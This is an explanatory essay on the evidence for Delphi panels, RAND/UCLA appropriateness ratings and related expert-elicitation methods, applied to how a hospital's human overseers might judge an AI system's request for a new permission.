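Reading and summarising a panel's reasons is slow work for people, but a language model could do it in seconds. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) describes a panel in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questionnaires as an extra respondent, supplied evidence, and helped the human facilitator develop some of the questions. The facilitator still ran the panel, choosing the sources Gemini could use, following up unclear answers, sorting the reasons and deciding what counted as consensus. Members answered only once, so nobody wrote feedback between rounds.

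The trial had three parts:

- Gemini tried to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert panels and guidelines from evidence available at the time. Speed and Metwally report full agreement on 38 of 40 items in their results, but 84% agreement on 32 items in their discussion.
- Six sleep specialists and Gemini separately answered 20 questions about chronic insomnia. Gemini agreed with the direction of the majority on 19. On the other, about a class of sleeping drugs, it gave an unqualified endorsement where the specialists worried about long-term data.
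- Panels of six senior experts answered 143 questions about endurance running and 159 about strength and mixed training. The running panel reached some form of consensus on 132 of its questions. Gemini disagreed with the strength panel on four.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the apparently strong agreement between Gemini and the experts. Restricting the sources Gemini could consult would not remove what it had learned in training, which may have included the published conclusions. Speed and Metwally give two cut-off dates for Gemini's evidence on the insomnia questions, December 2023 and February 2025, and the later one falls after the source consensus was published. A single facilitator judged how well Gemini's answers matched the experts'. Google also funded the study and employed both researchers.

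The more useful result for an oversight panel is that much depended on the facilitator. Speed and Metwally allowed a "conditional consensus" when members gave different ratings but their reasons pointed to shared conditions. In the strength study, 94 of the 159 items reached consensus this way. A facilitator may be right to treat "yes, for experienced lifters" and "no, for beginners" as compatible. At the hospital, a facilitator using the same reasoning could count the nurse's 60% as agreement that the permission is safe provided the system handles test codes correctly, even though her point was that it doesn't.

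In the running study, Gemini chose "neutral" or "unsure" significantly less often than the experts typically did, although its written reasons often mentioned conditions. In the insomnia study, unlike the specialists, it gave no reasons based on experience or practicality. If a model wrote the panel's summary in the same way, it might make a hesitant panel sound decided, or leave out the nurse's account of what happened on her ward. Speed and Metwally did not test this.

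The simulated panels of Bolger and colleagues would suit such a test. Each participant would answer a question, read the same set of earlier answers in one of three forms (a model's summary, a person's summary, or the unedited reasons), and then answer again. The experimenters could compare how much participants changed their answers, whether the new answers were closer to the truth, and whether participants could recall the minority's reasons. Since the participants never interact, each would count as a separate case.

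Whoever writes the summary reaches every panel member at once, and the members read it as their colleagues' opinions. They would probably be wary of an argument they knew came from the AI system. The system requesting the cholesterol permission should therefore have no part in summarising the opinions of the panel that rules on it. A different model would be better, but its summaries would need the same checks as a person's.

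### Checking a summary against the answers

With seven overseers, the hospital can largely avoid the problem by sending everyone all seven estimates and reasons in full. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists the full set of individual estimates as one form of Delphi feedback. But colleagues may recognise the chief physician's writing. The facilitator could lightly reword members' reasons if each member approves the new wording before it goes out.

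A panel of 40 would need a summary, and its figures are the easiest part to check. Each member chooses a code word and adds it to their answer, and someone other than the facilitator keeps a copy of all the answers. The facilitator then posts a list of code words and estimates where everyone sees the same version. Members check their own lines and confirm that there are as many lines as members, after which anyone can work out the median. Members have to choose the codes themselves because a dishonest facilitator could otherwise give the same code to two overseers who both said 5%, let them both check the same line, and put an invented answer in the spare line.

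Reasons take longer to check, because someone has to compare the summary and the answers in both directions. Tracing each sentence of the summary back to an answer exposes invented reasons. To find missing ones, the checker has to start with the answers and look for each reason in the summary. "Some members raised technical concerns" is true but leaves out the confused test codes. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, name a mixed membership and protection for minority opinion among the conditions in which changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate. The hospital should therefore quote the reasons for the highest and lowest estimates word for word, and ask the members who gave them to confirm that nothing important is missing.

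A summary can pass both checks and still be slanted by its order or emphasis. To test for this, the hospital could give the text, without the figures, to two or three people who have not seen the answers and ask them to guess the median and how many members were seriously worried. If they all guess none, but two of the seven members put the chance at 30% or more, the facilitator should rewrite the summary.

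All these checks should happen before round two. If someone finds an error only afterwards, the hospital should set aside the second-round answers and use the estimates the overseers gave before reading the summary.

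## How accurate the estimates and forecasts have been

A hospital that drops the second round usually loses little accuracy. On questions whose answers researchers could look up, most of a panel's advantage over a single person came from averaging separate estimates. Later rounds usually improved accuracy slightly, but in some trials they reduced it.

### Dalkey's almanac questions

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND paid students, most of them from UCLA, to estimate figures they could not know but could reason about, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Over 20 questions, the worst students were off by a factor of about 8 on average and the best by a factor of about 1.6, though much of that difference was luck.

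In one of the two experiments that compared Delphi with discussion, ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth than the discussion group's answer on 13 of the 20 questions, and further from it on the other 7. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. The discussion groups were also better organised than most committees. They drew a leader at random, listed everything they knew, and worked out several ways to reach an answer before settling on one.

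In the other experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. The median improved on 8 questions after the feedback and got worse on 4. After the discussion, it improved on 9 and got worse on 8, about what would be expected by chance.

Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell, whose graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi forecasts were more accurate than those of informal groups on 13 indices and less accurate on 2. Campbell then had the groups meet to agree on some of the answers. The groups that had used Delphi made seven of their nine answers worse, while the groups that had worked informally improved six of nine. Perhaps discussion helps people who have not yet compared their views systematically and harms those who have, but 18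 answers are too few to tell. These results only weakly support Dalkey's general claim that discussion usually makes estimates worse.

Dalkey's evidence on feedback is stronger. Between the first and second rounds, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. Dalkey points out that 64% of the medians that changed improved, which amounts to 40% of all 220 questions. The result is unlikely to be luck, since none of the 11 groups had more medians that got worse than medians that improved. But the gain in accuracy was small, and much smaller than the gain in agreement.

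Dalkey had one group explain any answers that fell outside the quartiles and sent a summary of the explanations to all its members, while a control group saw only the figures. The explanations did not improve accuracy. This conflicts with the 1996 experiment, in which reasons improved forecasts most, perhaps because students estimating the number of telephones in Africa had little useful information to share, whereas people forecasting political events had read different news.

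### What the count of studies contains

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the results of all the comparisons they could find. Delphi groups were more accurate than statistical groups in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and equally accurate in 2. They were more accurate than interacting groups in 5 studies, less accurate in 1 and equally accurate in 2. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, such as the nominal group technique.

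The twelve-to-two count is less decisive than it looks. In the list of studies that Rowe and Wright gave two years later, only five of the twelve found a statistically significant gain, and two of those five may be analyses of the same data. In another five, Delphi was ahead more often than not, or by a margin too small to rule out chance. The remaining two found a gain only under certain conditions. One was the study in which panels improved only on questions from their own fields. In the other, by Parenté and colleagues, predictions of when an event would happen became more accurate over the rounds, but predictions of whether it would happen did not. The hospital's question, whether the AI system will commit a violation within 90 days, is of the second kind.

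Many of these studies compared a panel's last round with its first. This keeps the people the same, but they may have improved simply by thinking about the question twice. Parenté and colleagues included a control group that answered again without feedback, and they found no advantage from feedback.

Rowe and Wright were cautious about their count because the typical laboratory Delphi differs so much from the original method. Most panel members were students with little to teach each other, and a mean or median alone would not have conveyed what they did know. Rowe and Wright therefore suspected that a Delphi run as its inventors intended would do better than the laboratory versions. That is plausible, but hardly anyone had run such trials. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that there are few validation studies and that these often omit the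 relevant conditions.

The evidence that Delphi is more accurate than interacting groups is weaker still. One of its five wins comes from Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974), who asked groups to describe the job of a dormitory counsellor. That task has no correct answer, and the study measured the groups' ideas and the members' satisfaction. Another win comes from an exercise in which groups chose equipment for a crew stranded on the Moon. NASA specialists supplied the answer key, but at least one reviewer doubted that it was correct. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropped two papers that had not tested the accuracy of numerical estimates, which left three wins, one loss and two ties.

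### Trials in which feedback did not help

Delphi's only loss to interacting groups, and one of its two losses to statistical groups, came from Gustafson and colleagues (1973). They gave people someone's height or weight and asked how likely that person was to be a man. According to Rowe and Wright, the Delphi groups' final estimates were less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items, and less accurate than those of separate statistical groups on six of eight. The best results came from groups that estimated privately, talked, and estimated privately again. Delbecq, one of the two inventors of the nominal group technique, co-wrote the study, so an independent replication was desirable.

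Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, tested both techniques with 324 students. They reused earlier questions about height and weight and added two more, on the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills that weigh a pound. Each student answered three times. Between answers, the nominal groups talked, while the Delphi groups received every member's estimate and reason, copied word for word. Other students thought the questions over alone, and the experimenters averaged their answers in randomly drawn groups.

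The order came out nearly the reverse of Gustafson's. The nominal groups had significantly larger errors than the other two, and the students who worked alone did slightly but not significantly better than the Delphi groups. Members grew more confident from one answer to the next whatever the procedure, and the nominal groups liked their procedure best. Boje and Murnighan also saw the Delphi and nominal groups drift further from the truth over the three answers, but this trend vanished when they reanalysed the data by the size of the error alone. (Their article of 1982, which supplies the other loss to statistical groups, has the same group sizes and seems to report the same experiment, so it is not further evidence.)

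Fischer (1981), in *When oracles fail*, compared probability forecasts made using simple averaging, open discussion, Delphi and the estimate-talk-estimate procedure. Pooling several people's forecasts improved them substantially, but he found no evidence that the pooling method made much practical difference.

Woudenberg reviewed 14 studies in 1991 and came to a similar view. He found at most a slight advantage for Delphi over unstructured groups. Häder (1996) quotes him in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* as concluding that accuracy depended largely on such things as the group leader's ability, the participants' motivation and the quality of the instructions. If he was right, the hospital has more to gain from a capable facilitator than from a careful choice of method.

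Häder stopped looking for the best method overall and tested one use of Delphi closely. Two panels, of 20 and 32 people, estimated how the public had answered questions in a survey. Members saw their panel's average and spread after each of the first two waves. The error shrank on 63% of the 58 estimates and grew on the rest. It fell on nine of the ten questions with four possible answers, but on only three of the eight with two.

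He also checked whether the true value lay between the panel's lowest and highest final answers. Dalkey had thought this very likely, but in 12 of the 58 cases, about one in five, the true value fell outside the range, even though nobody was trying to mislead the panel. A hospital that treats the highest of seven estimates as the worst case could therefore underestimate how bad things might get.

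### Four methods on the same questions

Graefe and Armstrong made the best direct comparison of the main methods. They randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods, and asked every group the same ten questions. Each answer was a percentage, such as the share of Americans over 65 in 2000. The fourth method was a prediction market, in which members trade contracts that pay out according to the correct answer, and the last price is the group's estimate.

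| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Compared with the average of members' first estimates | Compared with meetings, question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Significantly better overall | Better on 2, worse on none |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | No significant difference overall | Better on 1, worse on 1 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | No significant difference overall | Better on none, worse on 3 |
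| Unstructured meeting | 7.21 | Not tested | |

Meetings had the largest average error of the four methods, and Delphi's was 22% smaller. The overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant, however, and 11 groups per method is a small sample for detecting a gap of a point or two. Eight specialists had predicted the results beforehand, and none expected meetings to beat any other method.

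Delphi's gain over simple averaging is also a little less clear than it looks in the table. Graefe and Armstrong compared the median of the final answers, which they used as the Delphi result, with the mean of the first answers. Extreme guesses affect a median less than a mean, so part of the gain could have come from switching to the median rather than from the second round. Comparing the median of the first answers with the median of the final answers would have settled this.

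The gain was modest even though the Delphi members saw every individual estimate with its confidence limits, several summary figures and everyone's comments. Graefe and Armstrong attributed this to the questions, because the students all knew much the same things about them. They also thought the setting favored the meetings, because nobody in the room outranked anyone else. They would expect meetings to do worse in a hospital.

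Members' opinions of a method were a poor guide to how well it worked, so asking a panel afterwards whether the session went well will reveal little about whether its estimate is right. Nominal groups and meetings scored best on most ratings of the process. Delphi members perceived the most disagreement but were the most confident in their results, while members of the meetings were the least confident.

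*Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* describes a field experiment in which markets and Delphi performed equally well on longer-term forecasts. A hospital with seven overseers has little reason to set up a market, because the overseers could not see from it why the price had moved.

### Whether seeing other answers spoils a crowd

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether people should see each other's estimates at all. They had 144 students answer each factual question five times. Between attempts, some students saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all the answers, and some saw none. Among those who saw other answers, the estimates converged, but the group as a whole came no closer to the truth. These students also became more confident, and the true value ended up nearer the edge of their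 range of answers. Their final answers would have misled an outsider about both the figure and its certainty.

In other experiments, however, social influence made estimates more accurate. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, participants estimated uncertain quantities alone, discussed them online and then estimated alone again, and the second estimates were more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, offer an explanation for the difference. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40, where each person gave an estimate and then revised it twice. The group's average became more accurate when every member had equal influence, but it was more likely to get worse when one central member influenced everyone else.

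When people only move towards the group's average, the average improves only if the people further from the truth move more, which is the condition Bolger and colleagues set. If a member's estimate is *x* and she moves a fraction *w* of the way to the average *m*, her estimate changes by *w* × (*m* − *x*). When everyone has the same *w*, these changes add up to zero, because the distances above and below an average cancel out. The seven overseers' first estimates average 18%, and the average stays there if all seven move halfway towards it. It rises to 22% if only the five lowest move halfway, and falls to 14% if only the two highest do.

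Becker and colleagues found this pattern among their participants. Dalkey had also found that students who kept their first answers had been more accurate at the start than those who changed them. This is only a tendency, and a persuasive member with a wrong estimate can reverse it. A chief physician who speaks first has the same position as the central member in Becker's networks that performed badly, but in a Delphi hers is one of seven estimates.

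In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked an audience of 5,180 people general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers, from 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of all the original individual answers. The groups did not consult each other, so one group's answer could offset another's mistake.

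In all these experiments, including the successful ones, people first wrote down their own answers. The evidence therefore favours having overseers make separate first estimates, but not keeping them apart permanently. Discussion after the first estimates may help if nobody dominates it. A hospital with 20 suitable people might do better with four small discussions than with one large one, if the question is factual, like those in the experiments.

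### Facts that only one member knows

Almanac questions don't reproduce the way knowledge is divided among the members of a hospital panel. The nurse has seen the system confuse two test codes, and the laboratory technician knows something about the software that nobody else does. Psychologists study this situation with hidden profiles, problems whose best answer becomes clear only when members combine facts that each of them alone holds.

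Suppose all seven overseers know the same three good reasons for granting the cholesterol permission, and each also knows one good reason against it that none of the others know. If the reasons are equally weighty, each overseer would vote yes, based on three reasons in favour and one against, even though the group as a whole knows seven reasons against. If they voted without communicating, the result would be unanimous and wrong, and adding more overseers like them would not correct it.

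Discussion often fails to bring out information that only some members hold, because members spend their time on what everybody already knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups with hidden profiles, where the necessary information is split among members, were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. So neither a statistical group nor an ordinary meeting can be relied on when information is split this way.

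This limits what we can conclude from the accuracy trials about a panel of real specialists. According to Rowe and Wright, one of the studies that found no benefit from Delphi had given all its members the same information, so there was nothing for the feedback to improve. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to help substantially more when members have new information to share. Neither claim proves that specialists would benefit more, and a Delphi that sends back only medians would not reveal members' private information.

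Members of a nominal group can't repeat an idea that is already on the flipchart, so they soon use up the reasons they share, and later turns have to draw on what each person alone knows. A Delphi facilitator could get a similar effect by asking each overseer for a fact that the others probably don't have. If the form has room for only one reason, most people will write down a shared one.

Telling members why they were included also helps. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites an experiment by Stasser and colleagues (1995) in which labelling people as experts on their own part of the problem led groups to discuss more unshared information. The chair could introduce the technician to the others as the person who knows the laboratory software. Collins finds the evidence for appointing a devil's advocate more mixed, partly because people may not take an objection seriously if the objector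 doesn't believe it.

### Recent panels, and what they expected of AI

The newer trials use real forecasts and better feedback. In the Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues found that a group's combined estimate nearly always beat the individual estimates, and that the IDEA protocol's discussion and second round improved the estimates further, partly by clearing up what the questions meant. In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process*, Fraser and colleagues (2023) used a version of IDEA to judge whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. In a validation test, the groups classified 84% of the findings correctly. That is a good score, but it does not by itself show how much the discussion contributed.

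The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most ambitious of these exercises. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast the chances of human extinction and other catastrophes, along with many shorter-term developments. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 were experts on particular risks or on long-term risk in general. They first forecast alone, then debated in teams and revised their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting Existential Risks* that the two groups hardly changed each other's minds in months of debate. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

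Nobody can score those forecasts, but in 2025 the institute scored the questions that had come due. Neither camp was clearly more accurate overall, and both had badly underestimated progress in AI. The institute looked at high scores on three standard tests of language models and at an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the four actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For Olympiad gold by 2025, which AI systems reached that July, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

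These four results are less damning than four independent errors would be, because anyone who misjudged how fast language models would improve would have missed all four. There was no comparison group that forecast without debating, so it is unclear whether the debates helped or hurt. The results do show that a shared misjudgment can persist despite a careful procedure, motivated participants and plenty of written argument. The hospital's overseers face a similar risk when they estimate what an AI system will do, since they may all be picturing last year's system.

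### Which step brings the gain

Pooling estimates reduces the scatter between people but not an error they all share. Suppose individual estimates scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of *s* points, and the centre is *b* points away from the truth. The average of *n* independent estimates then has a typical (root-mean-square) error of √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*). With a scatter of 18 points and a centre that is 5 points off, one person's typical error is 18.7 points. Averaging seven people's estimates reduces it to 8.4 points and averaging 29 reduces it to 6.0, but no number of people brings it below 5.

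The errors of Dalkey's groups were larger than scatter alone could explain, so their estimates must also have centred on the wrong values. Adding estimates reduces only the error from scatter, so a designer can expect a large gain from the first few separate estimates and much less from enlarging the panel after that.

If the hospital's question were like Dalkey's, a second round would have about a 40% chance of improving the median, a 36% chance of leaving it the same and a 23% chance of making it worse. These chances depend on how accurate the first round was. When a group's first median was already very accurate, further changes tended to make it worse, and Dalkey suggested skipping the second round when one could tell that this was the case. Close agreement among independent answers is some evidence of accuracy. If seven overseers independently give answers between 8 and 12%, the facilitator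 could reasonably stop there, after checking their reasons for a fact that only one of them knows.

Asking for a range may be an easy way to improve estimates. In one of Dalkey's experiments, 30 people gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question instead of a single figure. Between rounds, their median improved on 10 questions, stayed the same on 9 and got worse on 1, the best result in the series. That experiment had no control group. A second experiment did, and the advantage there was not statistically significant. IDEA asks for ranges anyway, and the students had no trouble giving them.

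It is less certain that practice improves accuracy. Dalkey told one group the correct answer after each of 20 questions. Individuals' first estimates got better over the course of the questions, but the group's median did not noticeably improve.

A hospital can test whether a second round makes its own panel more accurate by including some questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many patients will telephone about a cholesterol message in the first two weeks. The facilitator records the median from each round and later notes which was closer to the answer. If the second-round median is closer on at least 15 of 20 questions where the two medians differ, the result would be hard to explain by luck. A result of 13 could plausibly be luck, as Dalkey found with his ten graduate students.

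## How policy and medical panels have fared

A hospital can test how well a panel judges facts by asking it questions with known answers, but no record or trial can settle whether patients have a right to their test results. For a question like that, the hospital can check whether a second panel reaches the same verdict, and whether the verdict changes with the members' professions. If part of the question is factual, it can also compare the verdict with later evidence. Medical researchers have made all these comparisons, mostly with panels that used the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method.

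### The RAND/UCLA method

Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the method in the mid-1980s to find out how often doctors perform operations that patients don't need and withhold ones they do. Clinical trials alone could not settle this, because they rarely cover the full variety of patients doctors see. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) calls an operation appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

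The organisers first review the research and write a list of patient types, each defined by symptoms, medical history and test results. These lists have ranged from about 200 types to more than 3,000. Panel members then rate the operation for each type at home, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). Next they meet for a day or two with a moderator. Each member has a sheet showing how the whole panel's ratings were distributed, with their own marked. They discuss the types they disagree on, rewrite any unclear ones, and rate everything again individually. Nobody presses them to agree. The meeting is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from differences that arose because someone was tired or misunderstood the description.

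The operation is rated appropriate if the median is 7 or more and inappropriate if it is 3 or less. Anything in between is uncertain, and so is any type on which the members disagree too widely, whatever the median. The hospital could adopt this rule and keep its ban whenever the verdict was uncertain, but it should add a separate box for "cannot judge". Otherwise, a rating of 5 can mean either that benefits and harms balance or that the rater can't tell, and more information would resolve only the second problem.

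Members lose their anonymity when they meet in person. Khodyakov (2023), a social scientist at RAND, describes an online version called ExpertLens, in which members discuss the first ratings anonymously on a moderated message board. The nurse and the chief physician could argue about the test codes there without knowing each other's identity, though the nurse's first-hand detail might reveal who she is.

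### Whether a second panel agrees

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues reported the main test of the method in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (1998). They formed three panels of nine for each of two procedures, coronary revascularization (which restores blood flow to the heart) and hysterectomy (removal of the womb). They chose the panelists at random from medical societies' nominees. The three panels for each procedure rated the same patient types separately.

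| Verdict | Agreement among the three panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularization is inappropriate | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularization is necessary | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

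The correction for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare. Suppose two hospital panels each rule on the same 100 requests from the AI system and each refuses 10, but only 5 of the refusals are the same. They disagree on 10 requests, so their agreement is 90%. If each panel refused 10 requests at random, they would agree on 82% on average, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Despite the 90% agreement, each panel allowed half of the requests that the other thought dangerous enough to refuse.

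Shekelle and colleagues found much the same on real patients. They applied each panel's criteria to people who had already had the operations. The share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, presumably meaning that the strictest panel's figure was twice the most lenient panel's. The share classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that such criteria could help compare populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients. That restriction is a problem for AI oversight panels, which usually rule on individual cases.

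Fitch and colleagues suggest that panels are most reproducible when they have solid research to extrapolate from, as with heart operations, and less so when they don't, as with hysterectomy. This is plausible, and discouraging for a hospital facing a new kind of request. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the two kappas for inappropriate operations are almost identical. The kappa of 0.83 for necessary heart operations fits the idea better, though nobody in that study rated whether hysterectomies were necessary.

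Panels also change some of their ratings when they repeat the exercise. In *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (2012), Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and found kappas of 0.64 to 0.81 for repeated ratings of several operations, compared with 0.52 to 0.83 between panels. Some of the difference between two panels would therefore probably appear even if their members were the same. They supported using the method to measure how often surgeons operate too much or too little. Shekelle co-wrote the review, so it is not wholly independent.

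### How membership changes the verdict

Panels chosen at random from one list are about as similar as panels can be, while panels from different professions differ more, and in a predictable direction. According to Fitch and colleagues, panels of doctors from a single discipline call more operations appropriate than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, the doctors who perform the operation rate it highest, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors.

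These ratings cannot show why. Surgeons may know more about the benefits, or they may accept a narrower margin of benefit over harm before calling an operation worth doing. A single rating from 1 to 9 doesn't separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about values. The hospital staff who run the AI system every day are in the same position as the surgeons, because they know the system best and have the most invested in it.

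*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compares a panel made up entirely of eye surgeons, a mixed panel that met, and a mixed panel that worked by mail. When the researchers matched the panels' ratings to 1,020 actual operations, 92% were appropriate according to the eye surgeons and the mixed panel that met, but only 70% were according to the mail panel. Perhaps the specialists at the meeting persuaded their colleagues, although the two mixed panels also had different members. Meeting does not always make this much difference. Other researchers compared mail-only panels with panels that met, on heart operations and hysterectomy, and found kappas of 0.57 to 0.76, about the same level of agreement as between two ordinary panels.

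On the full list of 2,894 patient types, the two mixed cataract panels agreed closely, calling 6.6% and 7.3% of the types inappropriate for surgery, but the eye surgeons called only 0.4% inappropriate. The disagreement hardly showed among the actual patients because they fell into just 259 of the types, and few fell into the disputed ones. Two oversight panels could likewise agree on nearly every request that the AI system normally makes and still disagree about an unusual one, such as a request to lift the ban altogether.

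### Verdicts and the evidence

Some medical panels' judgments can be checked against later trials. In 1984 a panel rated carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears the main artery in the neck, when only one randomised trial of it existed. Six more trials followed over the next 14 years. Fitch and colleagues report that the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 patient types and refuted none, which is a good record given how little evidence the panel had. But those 44 types accounted for only about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, so most of the panel's advice remained untested.

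Fitch and colleagues also cite a study by Kravitz and colleagues (1995) of patients who needed a heart operation by a panel's criteria. Those who had the operation died at a lower rate than those who did not, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. This supports the criteria, but the study was not randomized, and doctors may have avoided operating on the frailest patients for reasons that the adjustment missed.

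In an experiment in England, 16 groups rated treatments for irritable bowel syndrome, chronic fatigue syndrome and chronic back pain, first privately and then again after a meeting. Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, reported that what appear to be the same groups had 135 general practitioners and 42 mental health professionals. The final ratings agreed with the published research on only 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when members had received a review of the research, and when the research matched what clinicians already believed. Groups made up only of general practitioners agreed with the research more often than mixed groups did, so adding specialists does not reliably bring a panel closer to the evidence.

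Panels that rate hundreds of cases also sometimes contradict themselves, for instance by approving an operation for one patient but not for a sicker one. Organisers of a Spanish panel on heart operations found 90 possible contradictions among some 2,000 patient types and called the members back. The members unanimously agreed to change some verdicts, almost always towards approving the operation, though withdrawing an approval could have removed a contradiction equally well. Even if every inconsistency an AI system points out in a hospital's rules is real, the panel will still have to decide which rule to change.

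### Sackman's objections and what later panels did about them

In 1974, Sackman compared Delphi with the standards psychologists and education researchers had set for tests and questionnaires, and thought it failed nearly all of them. His main complaints were that vague questions produced ambiguous results, investigators had no repeatable method for choosing "experts", members gave snap judgments on complex issues, and the agreement came from group suggestion. He also said that hundreds of studies had appeared with almost no critical literature about the method. He admitted that he had not surveyed all the applications, and that he had only suggested his verdict on them, not proved it.

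Of his criticisms, the medical panels best answer the charge of vagueness. Their members rate an operation for a patient with a stated age, history and set of test results, which is much less vague than asking whether the operation is a good idea. Being this specific requires a list of hundreds of questions.

Sackman wrote in the 1974 report that expert and lay opinions were indistinguishable in many cases, and in his later book, *Delphi Critique* (Sackman, 1975), he changed "many" to "most". The medical studies show that a panelist's profession does affect verdicts, at least on surgery, but the effect is that specialists favour their own procedures. That preference is not the kind of expertise Delphi's supporters had in mind. Shekelle and colleagues drew panel members at random from experts nominated by medical societies, which at least gives others a selection method they can repeat.

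The book illustrates manufactured agreement with a figure on the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who describe the movement in front of each other converge on a shared estimate, although the light has not moved. A panel could converge in the same way on a moral question, with no independent way to check the answer. Recording wide disagreement as "uncertain" reduces the incentive to manufacture consensus, but it does not remove the meeting's influence on each member's second rating.

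Public bodies have not always wanted to protect panelists from pressure to agree. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, ran consensus conferences on medical technologies, where physicians, researchers and consumers heard evidence from experts and advocates. Fitch and colleagues note that these often lasted two days or more and did not end until the participants had agreed on a written statement. Such a statement is useful to doctors who want clear advice, but requiring agreement gives an advantage to the most stubborn or least tired participants, and readers cannot tell how many of the others gave in.

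Sackman also devoted a section to anonymity and accountability. If nobody knows who said what, an overseer can approve a dangerous permission without having to defend it. As a compromise, a hospital can publish the members' names and all their reasons, unsigned. The panel is then accountable for its decision and individual votes stay private, but no single overseer can be held accountable for a particular vote.

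Institutions kept using Delphi after Sackman advised them to drop it. Khodyakov and his colleagues found about 20,000 articles that used or discussed the method, nearly half of them from the 2010s and another third from the first two and a half years of the 2020s. This doesn't refute Sackman, who had already attributed the method's popularity to convenience, low cost and demand for expert opinion. His central point, that Delphi results stay suspect until someone checks them against an independent standard, also still applies to moral questions. No such standard exists for the patients' right to know, so the hospital can report what the panel concluded and why, but it should not present the verdict as a finding.

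### Recent panels on AI

Two recent Delphi studies show these problems in questions about AI. In the larger, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of the 24, the experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

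The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Consensus required at least 90% of the ratings to lie within one point of the median. They reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability items with a median of 5, the most vulnerable rating, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3.

Saeri and colleagues openly acknowledge some difficulties that Sackman would have recognised. When two experts each give a 15% chance of catastrophe, one may be thinking of deaths and the other of financial losses. A second set of ratings assumed "pragmatic mitigations", which the study deliberately described only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies. In either case, the average would combine answers to somewhat different questions. The study did better on accountability because many of the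 panelists signed the report as co-authors, although their answers were anonymous.

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in early 2025. Over the rounds, the experts became more sceptical that most of the measures were feasible. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory standards among the least promising.

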